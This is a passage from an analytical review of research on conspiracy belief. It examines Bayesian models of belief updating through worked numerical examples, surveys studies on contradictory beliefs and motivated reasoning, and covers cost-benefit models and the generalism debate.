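People in the same circumstances don't all believe the same things, so circumstances can't explain everything. Differences between countries accounted for only 24% of the variation in belief in López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo's data, and 8% and 16% in the two international surveys in *Free from conspiracies*. The rest was between people living in the same country, under the same government.

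Neighbours can still have very different information. One may have a sister who is a nurse, and the other a brother whom the police framed. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can give everyone the same information. When Frenken and colleagues did this with fictitious events, people who were generally more suspicious still found a plot more plausible.

A defender of the social account can say that those participants had different past experiences. As Ana and her neighbour showed, the same refusal to publish can rightly leave one person doubtful and another fairly sure. This is a good reply if researchers can identify the experiences independently, but the explanation is circular if they infer that a man must have been betrayed because he is suspicious. López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo measured knowledge of science, distrust of scientists, several other attitudes to science,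 engagement with it, age, sex and money troubles. Together, these factors accounted for 15% of the variation in belief within countries, and distrust alone accounted for 9%. Some of the remainder is measurement error, since they asked about only two theories, but much of it probably reflects real differences in belief.

More knowledge doesn't always make people agree more, either. In 2016, the political scientists Joanne Miller, Kyle Saunders and Christina Farhart found that among distrustful American conservatives, those who knew more about politics were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories that made liberals look bad. Liberals who knew more were less likely to endorse such theories about conservatives. A lack of information can't explain the conservatives' result. The more knowledgeable conservatives may have used what they knew to defend a conclusion they liked, or they may have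 known more because they followed partisan news.

People also choose much of their information. Suppose two brothers grow up in the same house with the same newspaper. Both read a forum post about a poisoned water supply. One finds it gripping and comes back the next day, while the other finds it silly and closes the page. Two years later they have different friends and have read different things. In a survey, their sources would predict their beliefs very well, even though the brothers had reacted differently to the first post before their friends and reading differed.

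## Can a consistent reasoner keep a conspiracy theory against the evidence?

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same official report because they disagree about how far to trust its writers. In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) argue that someone who still believes in a plot after reading the report may be following Bayes' rule exactly, even if this person seems to be ignoring evidence. On their account, keeping a theory despite contrary evidence doesn't by itself show an error in updating, though they don't claim that all conspiracy beliefs are rational.

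### What a failed prediction refutes

Evidence usually bears on a theory only together with an auxiliary hypothesis, a supporting assumption such as "the inquiry was honest". Poth and Dolega give the example of someone who thinks that Princess Diana is still alive. Photographs of her funeral count against this belief only if the press is honest. They rule out the combination of a living Diana and an honest press, but logic alone doesn't determine which of the two to give up. Philosophers call this the Quine–Duhem problem.

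Scientists face the same choice. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses this case to argue that explaining away a failed prediction, which psychologists often treat as a flaw in human reasoning, can lead to discoveries.

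The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a scientific research programme as a core theory with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists change these hypotheses and keep the core. Lakatos considered this acceptable as long as the changes led to successful new predictions. He called a programme degenerating if the changes only explained away failures. Critics have compared conspiracy theories to degenerating programmes. But Lakatos gave no clear rule for when to abandon a degenerating programme, so Poth and Dolega turn to probability theory.

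### Two people and one inquiry

Clara and Ben, two invented citizens, both think there is a 60% chance that ministers covered up a chemical leak. An inquiry then clears the ministers. Clara and Ben agree that if there was a cover-up, an honest inquiry would clear the ministers only 5% of the time. They put the chance of clearance at 95% in every other case, because an honest inquiry usually clears the innocent and a dishonest one clears almost anybody. Before the inquiry reported, they disagreed only about whether it was honest. Clara thought there was a 90% chance that it was, and Ben thought there was a 30% chance.

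In 1,000 cases like this one, Clara would expect 600 to involve a cover-up. By her figures, 540 of those 600 have an honest inquiry, which clears the ministers in 27 cases, and 60 have a dishonest one, which clears them in 57. The inquiry also clears them in 380 of the 400 cases without a cover-up. That makes 464 clearances, 84 of them in cases with a cover-up, so Clara's confidence in the cover-up falls from 60% to 18%.

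By Ben's figures, an honest inquiry investigates only 180 of the 600 cover-ups and clears the ministers in 9 of them. A dishonest inquiry investigates the other 420 and clears the ministers in 399. The ministers are now cleared in 788 cases overall, and 408 of those are cover-ups, so Ben's confidence that there was a cover-up falls only to 52%. Honest inquiries produced just 123 of the 788 clearances, so his confidence that this inquiry was honest drops from 30% to 16%.

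| | Clara | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a cover-up, before the report | 60% | 60% |
| Trust in the inquiry, before the report | 90% | 30% |
| Belief in a cover-up, if the inquiry clears the ministers | 18% | 52% |
| Trust in the inquiry, if it clears them | 80% | 16% |
| Belief in a cover-up, if it finds them guilty | 96% | 91% |
| Trust in the inquiry, if it finds them guilty | 99% | 83% |

A dishonest inquiry would hardly ever find ministers guilty, so a guilty verdict would be good evidence that the inquiry was honest. Ben therefore need not have a double standard, even though he would trust the inquiry if it agreed with him and distrusts it when it doesn't.

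In this example, each person's confidence in the theory and the auxiliary falls in proportion to how much they doubted each one beforehand. Ben had 40% doubt about the cover-up and 70% about the inquiry, and his confidence in them falls by 8 and 14 percentage points. Clara had 40% and 10% doubt, and her confidence falls by 42 and 10 points.

### Strevens's formula

Poth and Dolega take their general formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who published it in 2001. He considers evidence that completely rules out the combination of a theory, h, and an auxiliary, a, as if an honest inquiry never cleared guilty ministers. The probability of the theory then becomes

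P(h after the evidence) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] ÷ [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)]

Here P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary is true if the theory is true. The first bracket is the share of the theory's cases that remain possible given the evidence, and the second is the same share for all cases. This gives 0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 0.82, or 51%, for Ben and 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.46, or 13%, for Clara. Both figures are a little lower than before because we now assume that honest inquiries never make mistakes.

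The formula depends on how likely the inquiry would be to be honest if there had been a cover-up, which can differ greatly from a person's general trust in inquiries. Someone might think that 90% of inquiries into innocent ministers are honest, but that ministers who could hide a leak would corrupt 70% of inquiries into it. With the figures from the worked case, her confidence would fall to 52%, the same as Ben's. Many conspiracy theories include an assumption like hers, since people powerful enough to carry out the plot could presumably also fake evidence that it never happened.

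This makes it harder to say which excuses are unreasonable. Strevens calls the prediction of Neptune a "glorious" rescue and contrasts it with "desperate" ones, in which people cling to a theory and discard a better-supported auxiliary assumption. Poth and Dolega count Watergate as a glorious rescue. People who suspected a conspiracy assumed that the White House was lying when it denied involvement, and the Oval Office tapes later proved them right.

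They discuss the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines as a probable case of desperation. A photograph shows Gates getting the vaccine, and a believer might answer that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water. Suppose that before seeing the photograph, the believer was 30% sure of the theory and 95% sure that such a photograph would be genuine even if the theory were true. By Strevens's formula, her confidence in the theory should fall to 2%. If she stays at 30% and accuses the nurse, she has broken Bayes' rule. But if she had already thought that a guilty Gates would probably fake the photograph, and gave it only a 20% chance of being genuine, her confidence need only fall to 26%.

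Poth and Dolega would reply that the priors should reflect each belief's track record, and that the Gates theory has a poor one. This is sensible, but it places the fault in the believer's priors, not in how she responded to the photograph. A track record can also take a long time to build. After Neptune, astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This attempt to rescue Newton's theory looked much like the earlier one, but Vulcan did not exist and the theory was at fault.

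### The price of an excuse

Ben can protect his theory from an acquittal only by giving something up. If the inquiry had found the ministers guilty, he would have become 91% sure of a cover-up. Before the report, he expected an acquittal with probability 78.8% and a guilty verdict with probability 21.2%. Weighted by these chances, his two possible later beliefs average back to where he started:

0.788 × 52% + 0.212 × 91% = 60%

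Nobody who follows Bayes' rule can expect to become more confident in a belief whatever the evidence shows. If they count a denial as evidence for a conspiracy theory, they must count the absence of a denial as evidence against it.

Some critics think that believers break this rule. Poth and Dolega quote the philosopher Brian Keeley, who wrote in 1999 that a conspiracy theorist can construe all potentially falsifying evidence "as supporting, or at worst as neutral". Treating every result as neutral would be consistent. Someone who thinks the inquiry would report the same thing whatever had happened can ignore an acquittal, but must also ignore a guilty verdict. Ignoring an acquittal while counting a guilty verdict as evidence is inconsistent, and so is taking both as signs of a plot.

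The violation is hard to detect afterwards, because anyone can claim to have expected a whitewash. Researchers could detect it by asking people, before a report comes out, how likely each verdict is and what they would believe after it. Someone who gives the theory a 60% chance now and would give it 70% after either verdict is inconsistent, whatever their priors.

Poth and Dolega also argue that belief systems whose hypotheses fail repeatedly "must eventually fall". Whether they do depends on how the believer explains the failures. If Ben thinks that each new inquiry has its own separate 30% chance of being honest, his confidence falls to 43% after two acquittals, 22% after five and 5% after ten. To keep the theory, he would have to believe that the ministers had corrupted one inquiry after another. But if he thinks that a single group controls either all the inquiries or none of them, he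 learns almost nothing from acquittals after the first, and his confidence never falls below 51%. Changing his mind would take evidence from a source that he thinks this group could not control.

### When the same report drives people apart

Clara and Ben changed their beliefs in the same direction. Critics are more suspicious when the same evidence makes believers more confident in a theory and sceptics less confident in it. In 2014, the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that this can also happen to people who follow Bayes' rule.

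If two people agree on both likelihoods, as Ana and her neighbour did, Bayes' rule moves their beliefs in the same direction. Jern and colleagues found that people's beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

In a variation on the worked case, the inquiry's report either finds some fault with the ministers or finds none. A dishonest inquiry always finds no fault. An honest one finds no fault 5% of the time if there was a cover-up, and only 50% of the time if there wasn't, because even innocent ministers make mistakes. Clara thinks the inquiry is 90% likely to be honest whether or not there was a cover-up. Ben agrees with her if there was no cover-up, but lowers the figure to 30% if there was one, because he thinks guilty ministers would probably control the inquiry.

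Clara and Ben both start out 60% confident that there was a cover-up, and the inquiry's report contains no criticism. Clara's confidence falls to 28%. Ben's rises to 66%, because he thinks a controlled inquiry is more likely than an honest one to produce such a report. To be consistent, he must also accept that a report with some criticism would have lowered his confidence to 49%, since he would have concluded that nobody controlled the inquiry. The same critical report would have raised Clara's confidence to 74%.

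Strevens's formula can't produce this result, because under it the evidence can never raise the theory's probability. He assumes that evidence affects a theory only by ruling out its combination with the auxiliary. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is far stronger than it looks. Strevens defended his approach the same year, and they renewed their challenge in 2007. Poth and Dolega adopt his assumptions to keep their analysis elegant. The objection matters for conspiracy theories because believers often claim that a denial is positive evidence of a plot. Evaluating that claim requires the full version of Bayes' rule, with a separate likelihood for each combination of theory and auxiliary.

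Jern and colleagues' analysis does not establish how often real disagreements work like this. Their experiment suggested that people tend to revise their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicts, and they also reinterpreted earlier studies of polarisation. But it is fairly easy to find some background belief that would make a known result rational, so the explanation is much more convincing if researchers measure that belief before showing participants the evidence.

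People also choose which evidence to look at. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, argue that preferring sources on one's own side can be the best way to avoid a wrong conclusion. In their model, an undecided person should pick a neutral source, then sources closer to their own view as they become more confident. The proof uses the mathematics of quantum probability, but ordinary probability can give a similar result.

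Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a plot and can buy one newspaper. The friendly paper reports plots 95% of the time when they are real and 50% of the time when they aren't, while the hostile paper does so 50% and 5% of the time. If the hostile paper denies the plot, her confidence falls only to 68% and she still believes in it. If the friendly paper denies it, her confidence falls to 29% and she changes her mind. Reading the hostile paper therefore leaves her chance of a wrong conclusion at 20%, while reading the friendly one cuts it to 14%. This justifies choosing the friendly paper only if she does change her mind when it denies the plot. It doesn't justify the choice for someone who reads friendly sources because they never deny anything.

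### Dead and alive at once?

Believers who contradict themselves are much harder to defend. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, asked 137 people about Princess Diana's death. Those who believed more strongly that she had faked it also believed more strongly that someone had murdered her. Among another 102 people, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound also believed more strongly that he is still alive. Wood and colleagues traced the link to a general belief that the authorities were covering something up. Other researchers often cited the study as proof that conspiracy theorists accept blatant contradictions.

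But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that Diana died in an accident, a 15% chance that she was murdered and a 5% chance that she faked her death. The woman then learns that officials lied about the case, which she considers three times as likely under either plot as under an accident. Her probabilities become 57%, 32% and 11%. She now considers each plot about twice as likely as before, and her probabilities still add up to 100%. People who distrust officials more will tend to give higher ratings to both theories without believing both. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, similarly argues that distrust of the authorities can connect the two theories rationally.

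Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found an even simpler explanation. Someone who thinks Diana died in an accident will strongly disagree with both theories, so a sample with many such people will show a positive correlation between the two beliefs even if nobody in it accepts both. In four studies, the researchers asked 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States whether the official account of an event was true and how far they agreed with two incompatible conspiracy theories about it.

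Across all participants, the average correlation between belief in the two theories was 0.40. It was 0.43 among people who accepted the official account and −0.13 among those who rejected it. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was −0.25 when one theory implied that a person was dead and the other that the same person had survived. In the first study, the 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death gave an average agreement rating of 3.68 out of 5 to the claim that the government killed her and 1.31 to the claim that she faked her death.

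The negative correlations are less informative than they seem, because selecting people who reject the official account can produce them automatically. In a hypothetical public, 20% believe Diana was murdered, 10% believe she faked her death, and 2% believe both, which is the overlap expected by chance. If people reject the official account that she died in an accident only when they believe at least one of these theories, then everyone in the rejecting group who lacks one belief must hold the other. The two beliefs are therefore negatively correlated in that group, even though they are uncorrelated across the whole public. The study does show that the overall correlation is no evidence of contradictory belief. Researchers have to count the people who accept both theories to find out how common contradictory belief is.

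On average, fewer than 3% of van Prooijen and colleagues' participants endorsed both theories in a contradictory pair, according to Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) in *Still very much dead and alive*. But Miani and colleagues think that counting endorsements this way misses a lot of incoherence. They treat each rating as a probability, from 0% for "strongly disagree" to 100% for "strongly agree". A person is incoherent if their ratings for two theories that can't both be true add up to more than 100%.

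Miani and colleagues applied this test to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including those by van Prooijen and colleagues. Of the people who scored high on conspiracy belief, 58% were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those who scored low. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of such incoherence at 91% for the strongest believers and 3% for the weakest. Replacing people's answers with random draws from the same overall distribution of ratings produced less incoherence than in the real data, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

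The 3% and the 58% differ so much partly because the second test is far easier to fail. On a 5-point scale, someone who ticks the midpoint for one theory and "agree" for the other has given them 50% and 75%, a total of 125%. She may have meant only that she had no idea about the first and found the second plausible, and two incompatible stories can both be plausible. *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* (Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković, 2019) reports interviews with Serbians who had given contradictory answers. Some treated the theories as plausible possibilities. Others focused on what the theories had in common, such as distrust of the authorities, and gave little weight to the details that clashed. In the survey, beliefs in theories that merely seemed unlikely to be true together were positively correlated, but beliefs in strictly incompatible ones were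 not.

Sceptics also have less opportunity to fail the test, because two low ratings cannot add up to more than 100%. Miani and colleagues addressed both problems in a new experiment with 469 Americans, who read about invented events and gave explicit probabilities. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears on a skiing trip and returns three days later. Some participants rated both the probability that her father had secretly held her and the probability that he had not. These should add up to exactly 100%, so a sceptic can get them wrong as easily as a believer.

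People with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more likely to break the rule on such pairs, though their violations weren't reliably larger than other people's. They were also more likely to be incoherent about explanations that involved no plot, such as a fall from a cliff or an avalanche. Distrust of officials can't explain this incoherence, which Miani and colleagues attribute to a weaker habit of checking whether claims are logically compatible. They also found a separate tendency to overrate pairs of incompatible plots, which they attribute to a conspiratorial worldview.

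Correcting an inconsistency may not change what someone mainly believes. A man who is 90% sure that Diana was murdered and 40% sure that she faked her death is inconsistent, because the two claims can't both be true and their probabilities add up to more than 100%. He can become consistent by lowering the second figure to 10%, while remaining 90% sure that she was murdered.

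## What do rational-agent models leave unexplained?

Ben, an invented example, barely changed his mind when the inquiry cleared the ministers. He counts as rational only on the assumption that he initially gave the inquiry a 30% chance of being honest. Researchers who model real believers often have to assume such figures too, and with enough freedom to choose them, they can make almost any belief look rational.

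### Choosing the numbers afterwards

A modeller who chooses the likelihoods in a Bayesian model after seeing how someone's beliefs changed learns nothing about whether that person is rational. Suppose a man is 20% sure that a bank is hiding its losses, and becomes 60% sure after the bank denies it. His odds have risen sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2, so he has followed Bayes' rule if he thinks a bank with hidden losses is six times as likely to issue a denial as a sound one. If his confidence had fallen to 5%, a different pair of likelihoods would have fitted just as well. Unless someone starts out completely certain, some pair of likelihoods would justify any change of mind.

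In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis made this objection to Bayesian psychology in general. They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and the values of outcomes in many arbitrary ways to fit the data, which makes the models unfalsifiable. Griffiths et al. (2012) replied by distinguishing the general framework from models of specific phenomena. They agreed that anyone who claims people reason optimally needs strong constraints on the assumptions, but said that modellers commonly have them. For example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had collected real data on how various quantities are distributed and used those distributions as the priors. Bowers and Davis answered that even a successful model is weak evidence that people have the priors it assumes, because other priors might fit equally well.

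The objection is especially serious for conspiracy theories, because nobody can look up how often secret plots succeed. Before showing believers any evidence, researchers would have to ask them how likely the theory is, and how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true and if it were false. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident each person should be after seeing the evidence, and compare that with the person's actual answer.

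Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, ran a test of this kind on political claims. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 statements was to be true. Half the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans, and half of each set were true. After each rating, participants saw TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times in three. Later they rated every statement again. Someone who began at 40% and saw TRUE should double the odds, from 2:3 to 4:3, and end at 57%. A biased partisan would overshoot the correct figure when the news suited their party or fall short of it when it didn't. People who did better on the cognitive reflection test came closer to the correct figures, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased.

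Even this benchmark assumes that participants believed what the researchers told them about the signals. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who gives some weight to the stated account of a source and the rest to her own theory of where its signals come from. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the signals are random, then seeing TRUE should take her from 50% to 62%, not to 67%. She would look stubborn to the researchers even though her update was correct given her beliefs about the signals. Tappin and colleagues dealt with this in their second study by asking participants how informative they thought the signals were. Nobody reminded participants of the signals before the final ratings, so forgetting could also look like stubbornness. Real evidence about a plot also seldom comes as a single word with a known error rate.

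### Motive or prior?

A believer who dismisses an unwelcome report may be protecting a belief he wants to keep, or his prior beliefs may make the source look unreliable. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the results of the two usual experiments often fit both explanations. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion. In the other, they vary which party endorses the information.

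In a 2013 experiment by Kahan, some Americans read that people who accept climate change do better on the cognitive reflection test, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on the left tended to rate the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. This may reflect loyalty to one's own side, but it may also reflect prior beliefs, because the two versions also differed in whether the result agreed with what participants already thought about climate sceptics. Someone who is 95% sure that vaccines are safe similarly has reason to suspect the methods of a study that finds them deadly, whatever she wants to be true.

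People can criticise evidence and still be influenced by it. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were critical of research linking heavy coffee drinking by women to a disease. They still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that the problem is more fundamental than poor experiments. In the paper's model, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone without the motive who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose, for example, that wanting to believe in a plot always triples the odds a woman gives it. Her evidence alone justifies odds of 1 to 9, so she reports 1 to 3, or 25%. She then learns something twice as likely if the plot is real. Her evidence now justifies 2 to 9, which she triples to 6 to 9,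 or 40%. An unmotivated man who started at 25% would also end at 40%, and the two would still agree after any further evidence.

This result weakens the case that believers are rational as much as the case that their reasoning is motivated. A believer may have reached her view by wishful thinking even if a Bayesian model reproduces everything she says.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) tried to separate the two explanations by sending people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions, such as how refugees had affected violent crime. For each, they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge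 which. By their own estimates, each source was equally likely to send either message, so the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust its source.

Across nine political topics, participants in Thaler's experiment thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source if it suited their party. They trusted messages on neutral topics less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones. Thaler found the effect again a year later in a preregistered replication with new participants.

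The design works only if the figures people give are their true midpoints. If participants start out thinking the two sources equally likely, and tend to give figures that leave a 54.5% chance of the truth lying on their party's side, a 9-point gap would appear even if motives played no part. Thaler checked for misreported midpoints and found that they did not drive the result. The messages are still artificial, since people don't normally get news from a source that is always right or always wrong. None of the questions was about conspiracy theories either, so the experiment doesn't show how much motives contribute to belief in them.

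Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more natural information and relied on the fact that its order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. In their first experiment, they randomly varied which party appeared to back a real ballot proposal, and whether participants learned this before or after reading reasons for or against it. An endorsement from participants' own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason, but its effect was no larger when they saw it first. In the second, they randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal, and varied when participants learned their side. Among those who learned it only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The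 gap was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start.

Having to defend a position seems to affect how people read evidence more than party loyalty does. If the same is true of conspiracy theories, people who argue for them online every day may be more biased than people who quietly believe them. But the order in which people learn things can also affect what they remember, for reasons unrelated to their motives.

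### Models with costs and rewards

*Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind* (Rigoli, 2022) includes motives in the model itself. The model has five parts: prior belief systems, hypotheses, evidence, expected outcomes and a decision. The hypotheses are a conspiracy and at least one other explanation. A person's prior belief systems are general views, such as "people are mostly dishonest", that affect how probable each hypothesis seems. Evidence then changes these probabilities, and it has more influence if the person considers its source reliable. The expected outcome of each hypothesis is what the person stands to gain or lose by accepting it, given that it may be true or false. The person accepts the hypothesis with the best expected outcome.

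In an invented example, Nadia hears that her water company is hiding contamination. She thinks there is a 30% chance that its managers are dishonest. Dishonest managers would do such a thing 30% of the time, in her view, and honest ones 5% of the time, so her prior is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Then her tap water turns cloudy, which she considers twice as likely if the story is true. Her odds double from 1 to 7 to 2 to 7, and her confidence rises to 22%. If she dismisses a real cover-up, her children could fall ill, which she counts as a loss of 10. If she accepts a false one, she wastes money on bottled water, a loss of 1. Dismissing the story has an expected cost of 0.22 × 10 = 2.2, and accepting it 0.78 × 1 = 0.78, so she accepts it. With these losses, accepting is the cheaper choice whenever

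10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a cover-up. That is true once p passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. Her neighbour has no children and would lose only twice as much by dismissing a real cover-up as by accepting a false one. His threshold is 1 in 3, so at 22% he dismisses the story.

The evolutionary argument that false alarms do little harm implies a general bias towards seeing plots, but Rigoli thinks that the brain weighs the consequences of being wrong separately for each theory. His example is the theory that COVID-19 vaccines are a plot to reduce fertility. A young woman who wants children would lose a great deal by dismissing the theory if it were true. An older woman, who is at greater risk from the virus, might lose more by accepting it if it were false. The model therefore predicts that the young woman will be more inclined to believe the theory, even though she would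 hate it to be true. It also predicts that people will be drawn to theories from which they could profit. Rigoli suggests that this was why King Philip IV of France accused the Templars of conspiring against Christianity. Philip went on to confiscate their rich properties.

But a modeller can also adjust how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. Even if Nadia thought there was only a 1% chance of a cover-up, a modeller could explain her acceptance by supposing that missing a cover-up would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. *Betting on Conspiracy* (Tsapos, 2024) describes a model by Gabriel Doyle that makes this kind of adjustment. In his example, a believer starts with a 20% prior for a plot and then sees evidence nine times as likely if there is no plot. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to less than 3%. She accepts the plot anyway, because the model gives the conventional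 explanation a penalty equivalent to dividing its probability by about 55. Someone with a 5% prior and the same penalty rejects the plot. The priors explain why these two people differ, but without the penalty neither would accept the plot.

### Acting on a claim and believing it

Nadia can buy bottled water while thinking the company is probably innocent. Rigoli's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the hypothesis with the better expected outcome is "accepted and believed to be true". In *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), he compares this to an unconscious version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward for being right would be infinite. In one of his examples, a person's evidence makes climate change only 20% likely, but the person believes in it because the expected outcome is better.

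If costs change only what people do, Rigoli's model can explain why people take precautions but not why they are convinced. If costs also change what people believe, Nadia becomes convinced of something she has worked out is probably false, so she is no longer responding rationally to the evidence. Rigoli accepts the second possibility and treats it as a form of self-deception. His model may therefore describe how some people come to believe in plots, but it can't show that their beliefs are reasonable.

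He cites a 2009 experiment as evidence that the consequences of being wrong affect judgements of probability. Participants estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their answer than if he could do nothing. But someone who thinks the chance is 10% has a good reason to tell the father 30%. So the experiment shows that the consequences affect what people say, but they may not affect what people believe.

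Tsapos avoids the problem by requiring only "some form of minimal commitment" to a theory. One of her examples is the amateur detectives who still investigate the 1986 murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. She assigns a payoff of 50 to believing a theory that turns out to be true and −10 to believing a false one. The payoff for not believing is −2 if the theory is true and 10 if it is false, so commitment has the higher expected payoff once the theory is more than 28% likely. It makes sense for a detective to pursue a lead at those odds. But most people who completely agree or disagree with conspiracy theories in surveys seem to think that the evidence proves them right, and a model of tentative commitment doesn't explain that.

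Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, says a genuine belief changes in response to evidence and guides action when it is relevant. He thinks some people who say the Earth is flat have become so absorbed in a playful fantasy that they mistake it for a belief. A model of how beliefs respond to evidence would not apply to these fantasies. Levy considers such cases less common than some other philosophers do, because many strange claims are either sincerely believed or insincere.

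Researchers could test whether the stakes affect belief by varying them while keeping the evidence the same, then asking people to bet. If higher stakes lead Nadia to buy bottled water but she still bets that the company is innocent, the stakes have changed only her actions. Levy warns that people offered money for accuracy may give the answer they think the researcher believes, so the bet should be on something the researcher doesn't know either, such as the result of a water test due next week.

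### What the models take as given

Bayes' rule divides probability among the explanations that a person has thought of. Suppose a hospital closes, and a resident can think of only two reasons. She gives a 10% chance to a plot to sell the land and 90% to the official reason, falling patient numbers. Then she learns that patient numbers rose last year. She thinks the chance of such a rise was 50% if there was a plot, but only 2% if the official reason is true. Her confidence in the plot rises to 74%.

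If she had also thought of a shortage of nurses, she might have started with 10% for the plot, 60% for falling numbers and 30% for the shortage. If a rise in patients was as likely under a shortage as under a plot, her confidence in the plot would have reached only 24%. She follows the rule correctly in both cases, but the rule can't explain why she never thought of the shortage. Doyle calls this a missing hypothesis. Rigoli makes a similar point about the 2008 financial crisis. For someone whose only other hypothesis is that globalisation enriches everyone, a conspiracy of financiers may seem the better explanation for their hardship.

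The models also usually take a person's evidence as given. *Of tinfoil hats and thinking caps* (2021) reports two preregistered studies in which people who believed implausible conspiracy theories gathered less information in a search task. Belief in plausible theories showed no such link. Gathering less can be sensible if searching takes effort. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a plot, and independent news sources are each right 80% of the time. One contrary report would lower her confidence only to 69%, so if she considers only the next report, she has no reason to read it. Two contrary reports would lower her confidence to 36% and change her mind, but she never reads the first because she judges each report separately.

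Nobody has the time or memory to apply Bayes' rule in full. The inquiry case had two uncertain claims, and so four combinations to consider, but 20 claims would produce more than a million. People must take shortcuts. The philosophy paper *Belief* mentions one response, that human reasoning approximates Bayes' rule and apparent failures are errors of performance. Levy describes another account, from Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues, that departs further from the rational models. They propose that people form beliefs without effort, even ones that conflict with what they already think, but need effort to reject them. Someone could then hold two incompatible theories because she has never compared them.

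Changing one's mind may have a cost. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) measures this cost by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard mathematical measure of how far the new belief is from the old one. By this measure, the cost of moving from 90% to 70% confidence in a theory is less than a third of the cost of moving from 90% to 50%. A person whose evidence justifies 50% might therefore stop at 70%, because the cost of going further would outweigh the value she places on the extra accuracy. This could explain why people give up theories slowly, but only if researchers can measure the cost independently of how slowly they do so.

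### Why keep an idealised model?

Defenders of these models can reply that nobody expects real people to match them exactly. In *Modelling cultural evolution*, Jansson (2026) explains that when a model reproduces a pattern, its assumptions are enough to produce that pattern, though something else may be the real cause. Such a result can rule out bad arguments, such as inferring a bias merely because someone still believes in a cover-up after an acquittal. A simple model can also serve as a reference point, so that researchers add a bias only where the model fails. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) criticise the purest form of Bayesian psychology but conclude that a modified version is still worth pursuing.

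This defence is good as long as researchers measure the priors and likelihoods, because otherwise they can't tell where the model fails. Little and Nunnari report that when experimenters have given people evidence with a known error rate, people have generally updated their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but not by the right amount. Thaler adds that in the usual experiments on motivated reasoning, people have updated substantially too little. A conspiracy believer who gives too little weight to contrary evidence may therefore be making the same mistake as almost everyone else. To show that believers are unusually resistant, researchers would need to measure how far sceptics fall short of Bayes' rule when the evidence contradicts their views.

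## Are conspiracy theories suspect as a class?

The more probable a theory was at the start, the more contrary evidence it should take to change a believer's mind. Some philosophers think this prior probability should be low for every conspiracy theory, because something is wrong with the whole class. In 2010, Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named this view generalism and the opposing view particularism. Particularists think people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, as they would any other theory.

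Suppose a newspaper gets an anonymous tip that a mayor and a builder are hiding cracks in a new bridge. A generalist editor wants good evidence before sending a reporter, because stories about secret plots usually prove unfounded. A particularist editor judges the tip on its own details, such as who would have to know about the cracks and whether any engineer has inspected the bridge. In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) calls particularism the dominant view among philosophers but argues against it.

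### Popper's attack and Pigden's reply

The dispute goes back to Karl Popper, who attacked "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to this theory, explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. Popper compared it to Homer's belief that the plots of the gods decided the Trojan War. He accepted that people conspire, but thought few conspiracies ultimately succeed.

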